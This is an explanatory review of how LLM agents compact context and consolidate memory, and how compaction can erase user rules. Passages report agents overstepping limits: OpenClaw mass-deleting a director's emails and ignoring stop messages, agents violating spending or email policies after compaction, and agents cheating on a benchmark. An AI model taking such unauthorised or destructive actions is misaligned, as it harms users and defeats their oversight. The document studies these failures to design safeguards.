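*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) clears the context at every turn. The model writes a new internal state that combines its old notes with the latest search result, and the harness then discards the previous turn. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model succeeds only if it learns to carry the right facts forward. Because the model never saw its whole history at once, training hides from each token any text that was discarded before the model wrote that token.

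Frequent rewriting gives a model many chances to lose something. If each new version of its notes has a 99% chance of keeping the owner's instruction, the instruction has a 97% chance of surviving three summaries but only about a 61% chance of surviving 50 rewrites.

MEM1 trained a small model on pairs of questions and then tested it on up to 16 at once. With 16, the small model got 1.97 right on average, compared with 0.57 for a model twice its size that lacked this training and kept its full history. The small model's context also peaked at about a quarter of the length of the larger model's. The relative gain is large, but about two right answers out of 16 is still a very poor result, and with two questions the larger model did slightly better. The paper also didn't test a small model with the same training and a full history, so its results don't separate the effect of clearing from the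 effect of training.

The same procedure can hurt performance when the model hasn't been trained for it. On WebShop, GPT-4o's score fell from 25.5 to 13.8 when the harness cleared its context this way. MEM1's trained model scored 70.9 there, about the same as a larger model that was trained for the task and had a peak token count nearly three times as high.

Context-Folding, a 2025 method that Semenov and Dorofeev describe, does train the model to choose when to clear its context. The agent can open a side branch for a piece of work, then return to the main thread with a short message. The harness discards the rest of the branch. The shop's agent could open a branch to read the test log and return with the one line it needs. With Context-Folding, the main thread stayed at around 8,000 tokens while the agent processed more than 100,000.

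A reward at the end of the task was too sparse a signal to teach this, so the designers added penalties along the way. The model loses reward if the main thread fills more than half its limit without branching, if a branch strays from its stated purpose, or if a tool call fails. These penalties directly train the decision to fold, but they also build in the designers' opinion that folding is good, so if a model learns to branch often, that doesn't show that branching was the best choice for the task.

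### Reasoning that is already in the files

An agent's context also holds its own reasoning, much of which ends up in code, files or messages. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, argue that an agent can drop reasoning once its result exists elsewhere. The shop's agent may write a page of reasoning about the right order for tax and discounts, but that page adds little once the corrected code is on disk.

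Wang and colleagues restarted agents from the same point with different parts of their reasoning removed. In an office task, agents scored 0.87 with all their reasoning and the same with only the latest piece, but 0.76 when that latest piece was missing. In another test, where the agent had already written the relevant code to disk, clearing its reasoning left the score unchanged at 0.76. They present this as a sign that the reasoning had become replaceable, but the agent did about two and a half times as much new reasoning after the clearing.

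Hiding an error message caused a similar problem. The agent ran the command again and got the same error in all nine trials where the message was hidden, whereas it went straight to editing the code in all nine where it could still see the message.

The researchers also looked at 265 points in ordinary runs. Where an important conclusion existed only in the agent's reasoning, the agent later had to rethink or replan 67% of the time, compared with 36% where the conclusion was written down elsewhere. Harder moments in a task may explain part of that gap. Within the same tasks, the gap was about 20 percentage points, with a wide margin of error.

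This fits the failed fix quite well. Someone reading the final code can see the reason for it, but usually not why the agent abandoned rounding. The agent could safely drop that reasoning after writing it down, for example as a comment or as a test that fails if someone rounds prices too early.

The practical method built on this idea has weaker support. A small model rates how predictable each paragraph of reasoning is, and the harness removes the most predictable 80%, leaving actions and tool results unchanged. On 260 tasks, the average score rose from 69.9 with the full history to 71.8, and token use fell by 18.5%. But the gain came entirely from 60 security tasks, where the average rose from 47.8 to 70.7. Scores fell on coding tasks, from 77.0 to 70.6, and on office and web tasks. Across the 200 tasks outside security, the average fell by about four points.

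The security gain also doesn't seem to depend on which paragraphs are removed. In a separate test on 80 tasks, removing a random 5% of the reasoning raised the security score by 20 points, and removing all of it raised the score by 23. Something about the full history was hurting DeepSeek-V4-Flash on those tasks, and almost any change to it seems to have helped. For coding, these results are a reason to keep the reasoning.

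### A harness rule or the model's judgement

Wang and colleagues also compared several methods on the same 40 tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for all the agents. This is a rare test of SelfCompact and Self-GC by people who didn't design them.

| Method | Average score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Everything kept | 67.5 | 1.89 million |
| Sliding window, size 5 | 56.4 | 2.95 million |
| Sliding window, size 10 | 62.1 | 1.98 million |
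| Sliding window, size 20 | 68.7 | 2.02 million |
| Periodic summary, interval 3 | 60.5 | 2.21 million |
| Periodic summary, interval 5 | 70.2 | 2.37 million |
| SelfCompact | 65.9 | 1.57 million |
| Self-GC | 62.5 | 1.66 million |
| Predictable reasoning removed | 70.3 | 2.02 million |

Both methods that rely on a model's judgement saved tokens but scored lower than keeping the full history, while two well-tuned fixed rules scored higher than the full history and used more tokens. With 40 tasks, one task can move the average by 2.5 points, so most of these gaps could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues also had their own method to promote, and SelfCompact's designers wrote its conditions for maths and web research, not for office or security work. The test shows that SelfCompact's gains on research questions don't automatically carry over to other work, but it doesn't show that rules beat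 judgement.

A rule's settings mattered at least as much as the choice between a rule and a model. Widening the sliding window from 5 to 20 raised the score by 12 points. The smallest window used the most tokens, 56% more than keeping everything, probably because agents had to repeat work they could no longer see. A developer who tries to save money with a rule that keeps little context may pay more for worse results.

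The evidence for leaving the timing entirely to the model is weak. SelfCompact's advantage disappeared without written guidance, and the trained systems with the best results still compact at a fixed threshold. There is stronger evidence for letting a model decide what to keep. In *CompactionRL*, changing only the model that wrote the summaries raised another model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 49.0% to 55.5%.

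A harness can also enforce limits that a model usually, but not always, respects. Self-GC's planners are instructed never to touch the user's latest turn, but all three tried to in 4% to 8% of their plans, and the harness blocked them. For the shop's agent, a simple rule can hide the old test log and protect the owner's message. Recording that rounding failed, and why, needs the model's judgement, and the agent has to do it before the harness clears the evidence.

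## Whether consolidating memory between tasks helps

An agent has to choose quickly what to drop during a task, but between tasks a separate process has more time to consolidate its stored notes. Suppose the shop's agent has records of twelve refunds that failed last month. Consolidation might replace them with one line saying that refunds fail when the customer paid with a gift card. The agent then has less to search through and can apply the line to future refunds. But if the line is wrong, the agent no longer has the twelve records that could have exposed the mistake.

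### The comparison with sleep

Many designers of systems that consolidate memory between tasks compare the process to sleep. In the usual account, the brain's hippocampus records the day's events quickly and replays them during sleep, and the neocortex gradually learns what they have in common. Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Sleep*, summarize this as "the episode goes and the lesson stays", and they modeled a memory system on it.

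The comparison partly holds. An agent must record events as they happen but can find a pattern only after several of them, so it makes sense to do the two jobs at different times. Neuroscience gives less support for deleting the record of an event. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory in which the neocortex holds general knowledge while the hippocampus keeps the details of particular events. *Memory reactivation generates new, adaptive behaviours that reach beyond direct experience* cites a finding that sleep soon after learning improved recall of events ten hours later, but improved memory of the gist only after a year.

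Too much consolidation can also hurt. In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) simulated a "notebook" that stores examples exactly and a "student" network that learns by replaying them. When the examples followed a fully predictable pattern, more replay always helped. When they contained noise, too much replay made the student learn the noise and do worse on new cases. The researchers propose that the brain consolidates a memory only as far as this helps with new situations, and leaves the rest in its equivalent of the notebook. If they are right, the brain is a model for consolidating selectively and keeping the original episodes.

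The comparison with sleep fails more clearly because sleep changes the brain, while in most agents the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. Consolidation rewrites the notes, which the same model reads the next day. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, compare this to keeping a diary. Someone who writes a lesson in a diary has to look it up to use it, while someone who has absorbed the lesson always has it.

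Xu and colleagues also work out when the difference matters. Suppose the shop has 50 special offers and any two can combine at checkout, which makes 1,225 pairs. The agent's notes cover a share s of the pairs, and the model gets a share a of the others right by reasoning from the examples in its notes. Its accuracy is then at most

s + (1 − s)a

so to reach a target g, the notes must cover at least (g − a)/(1 − a) of the pairs. With a = 0.6 and a target of 0.9, that is three quarters of them, or 919 pairs. If the offers combine according to some simple rule, a model that learned from the same examples by changing its weights might need far fewer.

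But the limit disappears if the model can already work out 90% of new pairs from examples, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They report no experiment with a leading model. They also recommend keeping facts that change in notes, because a person can inspect and delete a note without altering the model.

### One rule for each group of failures

*Let Them Sleep* calls its system Recursive Self-Pruning Memory, or RSPM. It works like this:

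1. The agent does its tasks, stores a record of each, and looks up similar records when it starts a new one.
2. After every ten tasks, or sooner if failures suddenly become more common, the system starts a "sleep".
3. It groups the recent failures and writes one short rule for each group.
4. It deletes the records that produced the rules.
5. If a rule holds in three different contexts, the system applies it to a whole category of problems. After five, it treats the rule as universal.

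Rules also fade. A rule written at time t₀ with strength P₀ has, at time t, a strength of

P = P₀ · δ^⌊(t − t₀)/W⌋

The brackets mean "round down", so the strength stays level for each period W and is then multiplied by δ, a number below 1. The system retires the rule once its strength falls below a threshold. The paper gives no values for δ or W. For example, with P₀ = 1, δ = 0.5, W = 20 tasks and a threshold of 0.2, the rule has a strength of 1 for the first 20 tasks, 0.5 for the next 20 and 0.25 for the 20 after that. At task 60 the strength drops to 0.125, so the system retires the rule.

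Reinforcement prevents this, so a rule about gift cards should last if refunds come up every week, but a rule about closing the yearly accounts would probably be gone before the agent needed it again. A good rule also prevents the failures that showed it was needed, so if only new failures count as reinforcement, the agent has to fail again to keep the rule. The paper doesn't say what counts as reinforcement, only that old lessons "have to be re-earned".

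In the largest test, a simulation built from the difficulty ratings of SWE-bench problems, RSPM raised the share of software problems solved from 40.0% to 49.1%. The gain was 5.4 points on problems rated at under 15 minutes and 13.2 points on those rated at over four hours. The test involved no real repairs, so the result depends on how the researchers modelled the effect of a rule.

The other tests are better evidence. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about very long conversations, RSPM answered 72.8% correctly, 7.6 points more than ordinary retrieval, and its store levelled off at about 472 entries instead of 675. On 1,363 questions about facts that had changed, 92.5% of its answers were consistent with the latest facts, compared with 80.6% for ordinary retrieval.

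In that last test, a competing method that was given the outdated values in advance and deleted every document containing one scored only 88.4%. If an email says that delivery to Ireland used to cost €6 and now costs €8, deleting everything that mentions €6 also deletes the notice of the change. A version of RSPM that looked for conflicts by matching keywords scored 79.5%, slightly worse than no upkeep.

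RSPM also failed badly on one LoCoMo conversation, in which the agent got about 35% of the questions wrong anyway. The system slept 21 times, deleted 43% of the store, and finished 19.5 points below ordinary retrieval. With 154 questions per conversation, sleeping every ten questions would give 15 sleeps, so the rise in failures probably triggered at least six more. Chauhan and colleagues attribute the result to their assumption that a memory involved in a failure had caused it. The assumption works when the memory is out of date, but on a hard task the agent may fail even though the memory is fine. Deleting good memories can then cause more failures, which lead to more deletion.

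### Consolidating into the model

A different approach changes numbers inside the model, which is closer to what sleep does. Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, use a network with two kinds of memory. One is the usual cache, which holds detailed values for every token in the context window. The other is a set of "fast weights", a table of numbers of fixed size that changes as the model reads. In a simple version, each token updates the table S by

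S ← αS + βvkᵀ

where k acts as a label for the token and v as its content, α sets how much of the old table survives, and β sets how strongly the new entry goes in. The table never grows, so new material partly overwrites old.

When the context window is full, the model stops taking input and processes the text in the window N times, updating the fast weights on each pass. It then clears the cache and continues reading. It answers questions in a single pass, and its only record of the cleared text is in the fast weights. Lee and colleagues train the model through this whole process, so it learns to store what it will need for later answers. With N = 1, it is an ordinary network of this type.

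The first test used Rule 110, a fixed rule that turns one row of zeros and ones into the next. The model read four rows of 24 digits, losing each before it saw the next, and then had to give the first digit of each row after 32 steps of the rule. With one pass it got about 10% right, little better than guessing. Two passes gave about 20%, and three or four gave over 30%. Extra steps make the problem harder without making the rows longer, so the model seems to have trouble working something out from the text before it disappears, rather than storing it.

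In the second test, the model read a scrambled list of links between up to 75 points and then had to follow a chain of them from memory. Only the model with four passes began to learn to follow chains of 16 links.

The researchers also adapted two small pretrained models to maths problems of 2,000 to 3,300 tokens. On problems with six arithmetic operations, Ouro 1.4B improved from 41.9% with one pass to 61.5% with four, and Jet-Nemotron 2B improved from 74.2% to 81.2% with six. The gains were smaller on eight-operation problems, from 21.0% to 27.2% for Ouro and from 35.1% to 38.8% for Jet-Nemotron.

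These results show that a model can use a pause to prepare for losing its context, but not that it can carry lessons from one task to another, because the fast weights start from zero with each new problem. The experiments compare more passes with fewer, so they don't test whether fast weights would work better than a written summary. Training also slows roughly in proportion to the number of passes.

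*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), a different paper with a similar title, has the longer-term goal of replacing the division between training and use with a cycle. The model would take in temporary information while "awake" and consolidate it while "asleep".

Studies of longer-term memory in weights give a reason to keep the notes as well. *Route to Remember* (2026) trained a user's history into a model, which worked well for recent facts. But the model forgot facts as they aged and couldn't tell when a fact had never been recorded, so the paper's system checks its answers against a text store. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) studied a simulated agent with a body. Giving a model written memories to read raised its success rate by 34 points without changing its weights. In the preregistered comparison, a model with memories to read beat one trained on them by 23 points.

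### Consolidators that can reread the original

RSPM deletes the record as soon as it has written the rule, but *Auto-Dreamer* keeps it. After each session, a model adds notes to a memory store, each linked to the transcript it came from. Every few sessions, a second model, the consolidator, gathers the new notes and any old ones the agent has used recently. It can read the linked transcripts before it writes a new set of notes to replace the whole group. Anything it leaves out is removed from the store but remains in the transcripts.

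In *Auto-Dreamer*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the consolidator by having an agent attempt tasks with the new notes. They rewarded the consolidator for the agent's success and added a bonus that was larger the worse the agent did when some of the notes were hidden at random. Duplicates add nothing to the bonus because hiding one of two identical notes makes no difference, and harmful notes lower it because the agent does better without them.

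The researchers trained the consolidator only on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, but also tested it on household tasks (ALFWorld) and web tasks (WebArena). The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Memory | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 30.8% | 44.6% |
| Best other system | 34.1% | 58.4% | 52.0% |
| Consolidator before training | 31.4% | 59.2% | 46.6% |
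| Consolidator after training | 41.1% | 60.2% | 52.3% |

On ScienceWorld the notes took up about 7,000 tokens, compared with 81,000 for the best competing system. The advantage nearly vanished on WebArena, where a simpler system did about as well with equally few notes. Training the consolidator made a large difference on two of the three tests, which suggests that prompting alone doesn't make a model consolidate well.

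One ScienceWorld task was to put a living thing in a red box in the kitchen. The agent failed with unconsolidated notes that specified a blue box in the living room and a green one in the bathroom, but succeeded with a consolidated note to use whichever box and room the task specified. Generalizing the notes also caused failures when the agent needed specific details. In an ALFWorld task, the agent had to look at an alarm clock under a lamp. The trained consolidator had replaced the locations of the clock and the lamp with general advice on examining objects, and the agent kept searching the wrong desk.

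On ScienceWorld, consolidating every ten sessions worked better than consolidating after every session, which left little to compare, or every 20 sessions, which left too much to handle at once.

Anthropic's "dreaming" feature, which builds a new memory store from an old one and past transcripts, has a similar structure. A dream covers 1 to 100 sessions, usually takes minutes to hours, and costs the ordinary price per token. Developers can tell it what to focus on or leave unchanged, but Anthropic warns that telling it to correct a particular sentence generally won't work, because the process doesn't edit the old text line by line. If a dream fails partway through, the partial result remains for inspection.

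Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says that dreaming can find patterns no single session reveals, such as a mistake that several agents keep making. Developers can let the system adopt each new memory store without a review. The announcement's only figure for dreaming comes from Harvey, a legal software company, whose agents completed about six times as many tasks in its own tests. Harvey's agents used dreaming to remember details such as workarounds for particular file types. The announcement doesn't give the original completion rate, so the rise could have been from 1% to 6% or from 15% to 90%. Dreaming was still a research preview in November 2026.

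### What repeated rewriting does

As new sessions arrive, a model rewrites notes that it or another model has already rewritten. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a failure of this process that they call "context collapse". An agent working through AppWorld, a test that involves everyday apps, rewrote all its accumulated advice after each task. At step 60 the advice ran to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the advice to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no advice.

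This is a single case, chosen because it was dramatic. The paper's remedy, ACE, stores advice as separate numbered items, each with a count of how often it helped or harmed. A model proposes a few new items at a time, and ordinary software adds them to the list and removes near-duplicates, so no single step can erase the whole list. ACE outperformed the other methods tested by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks.

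Gradual damage is harder to notice, and it can happen even when every lesson comes from a correct solution. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it write lessons from them, updating its notes after every puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions in one go, it still solved all 19. (The paper's abstract says that the model failed on 54% of the puzzles, but the results show that it solved roughly that share.)

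If puzzles are chosen because a model once solved them, some of those successes may have been lucky, so a lower score on a second try would be unsurprising. In a larger test on 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. Selection can't explain this decline, because both averages cover the same puzzles.

The researchers then varied what the model could do to its notes as it worked through the same solutions in the same order:

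| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions and write no notes | 76.6% |

Deleting whole notes raised accuracy by 14 points compared with only adding notes, while rewriting them lowered it. The notes were also worse when the model could see its earlier attempts, presumably because it built on their mistakes. Even the best set of notes did worse than the solutions it came from.

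Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the model often combined lessons from unrelated kinds of problem. It also dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. The shop's agent might make both mistakes by turning "check with the owner before refunding gift cards" into "check with the owner before refunding".

More capable models declined later, but they still declined. In another test, a coding agent could inspect, revise or delete anything in its memory. With GPT-5.5, it scored 78% without memory; with memory, it peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 40%, 58% and 48%, so that agent still ended above its score without memory. Some fall from the best score in a series is normal because that score is partly luck, but two other models dropped 22 points. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points, so the length of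 the notes does not seem to be the cause. Seven published memory systems, including ACE, also declined from their peak in at least one setting.

The study's alternative, keeping every original record, suited these tests because all the records fitted in the prompt. The researchers accept that an agent can't keep every record forever. In AgingBench, plain retrieval got worse at finding the right fact as its store filled.

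### Checking notes against an unedited record

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a note changes as a model rewrites it. A user says that they like mildly spicy food. The note becomes "likes spicy food" and then "loves very spicy food", each version a plausible summary of the one before. In the end, the agent suggests chicken wings made with one of the hottest peppers in the world.

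The proposed SSGM framework keeps working notes that the agent can change and a separate, append-only log of the original observations. At regular intervals, the system compares the notes with the log and corrects them. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the error could reach Tε after T rewrites. With a correction every N rewrites, it can reach only about Nε, plus whatever error the correction leaves behind. For example, if ε is 0.01 on a scale where 0 means that the note still has its original meaning, the error could reach 1 after 100 rewrites, but a correction every ten rewrites would limit it to about 0.1.

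The result assumes that the correction works, which is the hard part because a model has to read the log and could misread it in the same way as before. Lam and colleagues present SSGM as a design and have not tested it. The puzzle experiments offer some indirect support, since the notes that GPT-5.4 wrote from the full set of solutions stayed reliable and the ones it kept revising did not. Lam and colleagues' measure of error may also miss important differences, because it compares sentences by general meaning and could score "likes mildly spicy food" as quite close to "loves very spicy food".

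According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, its service saves a permanent version of a memory each time it changes, so a developer can read and restore earlier versions. Dreams can also read the original transcripts, but only for the sessions the developer includes, and a busy agent could pass the limit of 100 sessions in a few weeks. Unless the developer includes the old sessions again, later dreams will have only the rewritten note as a record of what the user said early on.

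SSGM also checks each new note before saving it and rejects any that contradicts a protected list of core facts. This would stop some invented facts, but Lam and colleagues point out that it could also reject a real change, such as a customer's new address when the old one is on the list.

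## Whether clearing erases the rules an agent was given

Compaction can remove a rule as easily as a fact, and the agent may be unable to recover the rule. At step 12 of the checkout repair, the shop's owner told the agent to leave the payments file alone. At step 40, a model summarising the work has to record the next step, which is to correct the order of tax and discounts. The owner's instruction has no bearing on that step, so the summary may omit it. The instruction matters only if the agent later considers editing the payments file, and by then the summary may be all that remains of the conversation.

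Clearing can erase an agent's rules in a single step, whereas goal drift and the loss of detail from rewriting notes are gradual. After losing its rules, the agent may otherwise work normally.

### A deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote that OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, had begun deleting emails in bulk after losing an instruction to wait for approval (quoted in Willison, 2026). Yue had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. The deletions continued after three messages telling it to stop, so Yue ran to the computer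 to shut it down. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

The explanation comes from Yue, who wasn't sure it was complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later reply in which Yue describes trying to delete every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files beforehand and possibly missing one. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored the messages telling it to stop, since those were new.

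In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b, an inbox of 460 emails and OpenClaw's summarising prompt. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of them. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

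The 100 sessions continued from only 20 different summaries, so these percentages are less precise than they look. The agent was also further through the inbox after compaction, which may have made deletion a more natural next step. The fairer comparison is with sessions that continued from the same summaries but in which the user repeated the rule. The agent deleted something in 13 of those sessions, compared with 30 when the user did not repeat the rule. In one of the 13, the agent asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool.

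### Policies and safety norms

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested nine rules on seven models. In each test, the agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and then did other work to lengthen its history. It was then asked to do something the rule forbade, and a program checked its tool call for the forbidden action. The table shows how often each model took that action. Each single-model figure is based on 27 runs.

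| Model | No rule given | Rule still in context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Five of the rules were company policies, such as a $100 spending limit. The other four were safety norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the policies and 6 points for the norms, an 8.3-fold difference. The exact ratio means little because the smaller figure reflects about five violations in 84 runs. The direction makes sense, though, because training already discourages a model from giving out social security numbers,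 whereas it can learn that an email to an outside lawyer is forbidden only from the rule. The shop owner's instruction about the payments file is like the company policies in this respect.

There is good evidence that agents break the rule because it is missing from the summary. In 81 runs after compaction, judge models checked whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 runs where it didn't. When Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, the model broke it 60% of the time, and putting the rule back into the same summary reduced this to zero.

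Both the model that writes the summary and the model that acts on it seem to affect how often rules are violated, though Chen concludes that only the summary writer matters. With summaries by DeepSeek, violation rates ranged from 33% when Claude was the agent to 93% when DeepSeek was. With summaries by GLM, they ranged from 7% to 13%.

The 30% average also depends on the word limit for the summaries, which Chen deliberately set low. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Violations were higher with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds.

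An agent that loses a rule won't necessarily break it. Wang and colleagues also took 126 instructions from real software projects. Summaries kept at most 29% of them, but a model given those summaries chose the compliant option more than 80% of the time, compared with about 93% when the researchers added the instruction back. Santos-Grueiro's *Ghost in the Context* (2026) recorded no unsafe proposals in 90 behavioural trials, and therefore treats a missing rule as a fault in the model's input, not as proof that the model will misbehave.

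### Stronger models and real users

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models on work lasting hours. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from its behaviour and documentation under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping or adapting the original. The summarising prompt included a specific request for constraints that should persist, but the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules out of three, and the tenth, written from earlier summaries, omitted an average of 1.93.

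Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. This study can't show that lost rules lead to cheating, because the cheating began before the first compaction. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include it in a summary.

Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions. The next summary dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A half-built feature leaves traces in the code, so the agent can often work out what the user wanted, but an untouched file doesn't show that the user asked the agent to leave it alone. Benchmarks that score only the finished program would miss most of this loss. The study didn't measure how often agents went on to break the instructions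 they had lost.

### Whether a full history keeps rules better

An agent that keeps its whole history never deletes its rules, but a rule at the start of a long history may still have little effect. Wang and colleagues placed a rule at the top of a history of about 100,000 tokens, then asked models to choose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it, so guessing would score 50%.

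| What the model read | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no rule | 46% | 45% | 38% |
| Full history, rule at the start | 65% | 46% | 39% |
| Summary of that history | 59% | 60% | 46% |
| Summary, with the rule added at the end | 98% | 100% | 99% |

gpt-oss-120b followed the rules somewhat more often with the full history than with a summary. The gap was much wider in a test of six of the rules where the model could write its own reply or call a tool. It followed the rule 73% of the time with the full history, 32% with the summary, and nearly always when the rule was added after the summary. For the other two models, a rule at the start of the full history made almost no difference. All three are open models, and the strongest commercial models may well do better.

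Rules can also lose their effect in much shorter histories. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, had agents read eight formatting rules and then investigate a software fault, without compacting their history. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, but always included a required incident number. Gemma 4 31B followed both rules throughout.

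Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade while requirements persist, but Mistral still obeyed three of the five prohibitions at least 87% of the time at turn 25. The model may keep following some rules and not others because it copies its earlier replies, much as it repeats its own mistakes in sums. Each incident number in those replies is an example of following a rule, and each bullet point is an example of breaking one. Gamage considers this explanation but thinks it more likely that the rules get less of the model's attention as text accumulates.

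These results count against careless clearing, as well as against leaving an important rule in ordinary conversation and expecting the model to follow it 100,000 tokens later.

### Keeping a rule in force

Developers can exempt a rule from compaction, reload it from a file, or enforce it with software outside the model. These remedies offer different guarantees:

| Remedy | What it can guarantee | What it can't guarantee |
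|---|---|---|
| Text exempt from compaction | The model sees the exact rule after every summary | That the harness identified every rule, or that the model obeys |
| Rule reloaded from a file | The model sees the rule again, including in new sessions | That someone wrote it down, that it is still current, or that the model obeys |
| Limit enforced by software | An action that matches the limit is blocked or needs approval | That the limit covers every way of doing the same thing |

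Chen's version of the first remedy, called constraint pinning, copies rules into a protected store and reinserts them after each compaction. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0% in all seven models. The agents completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary context, so pinning didn't make them too cautious.

Pinning works only for rules that the harness can find and quote, so it doesn't cover expectations that the user never states. Many harnesses already protect the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in that message. But users often state rules later, in conversation, and protecting the system message wouldn't preserve an instruction that the shop's owner gave at step 12.

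To catch such rules, Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a separate list. The list kept between 90% and 95% of the rules. Telling the summarising model to preserve them worked much less well. In the hardest setting, it kept at most 38%, compared with 90% for the list. But the list needs upkeep too, because the small model only adds to it. If the shop's accountant changes software and the owner lifts the ban on editing the payments file, the old rule stays beside the new one.

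An agent can break a rule it can see, as happened in the 13 sessions with deletions after a reminder. Chen's results may have been so much better because those agents had to make only one tool call after compaction, while the inbox agent could continue for many steps. Protected text also takes up space. Santos-Grueiro recommends that the harness check whether all the active rules fit and stop if they don't, instead of shortening them.

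One advantage of a file is that a person can read and correct it. In Claude Code, most of the material loaded at the start of a session returns after compaction. But Anthropic warns that rules attached to particular folders or file types enter the conversation only when the agent opens a matching file, so compaction summarises them along with everything else. It advises putting any rule that must persist in the main instruction file. According to TechBriefly, Yue's agent similarly saved a rule to its memory after the deletions, forbidding bulk email operations without approval. That rule helps only if the harness shows it to the model at the right time.

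Limits enforced by software don't depend on the model's memory. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that Claude Code checks "deny" rules before an action runs, and that a user's later request can't override them. An "ask" rule makes the agent wait for approval. The same page warns that compaction can remove a limit the user states only in conversation. In the recreated inbox, the delete tool had no such check. If it had required approval, the agent would have had to wait for it before deleting anything, even after losing the instruction.

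But software has to recognise an action to block it. It can easily block changes to one named file, but a rule against one delete command may miss a script that does the same thing, and no simple check can enforce an instruction to be patient with angry customers. Approval also depends on people paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but a user who approves nearly everything could also approve a harmful one.

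The shop could use software to block edits to the payments file, and the project's instruction file could give the reason. The agent would then know not to look for a way around the block, and the owner would know when to remove it.
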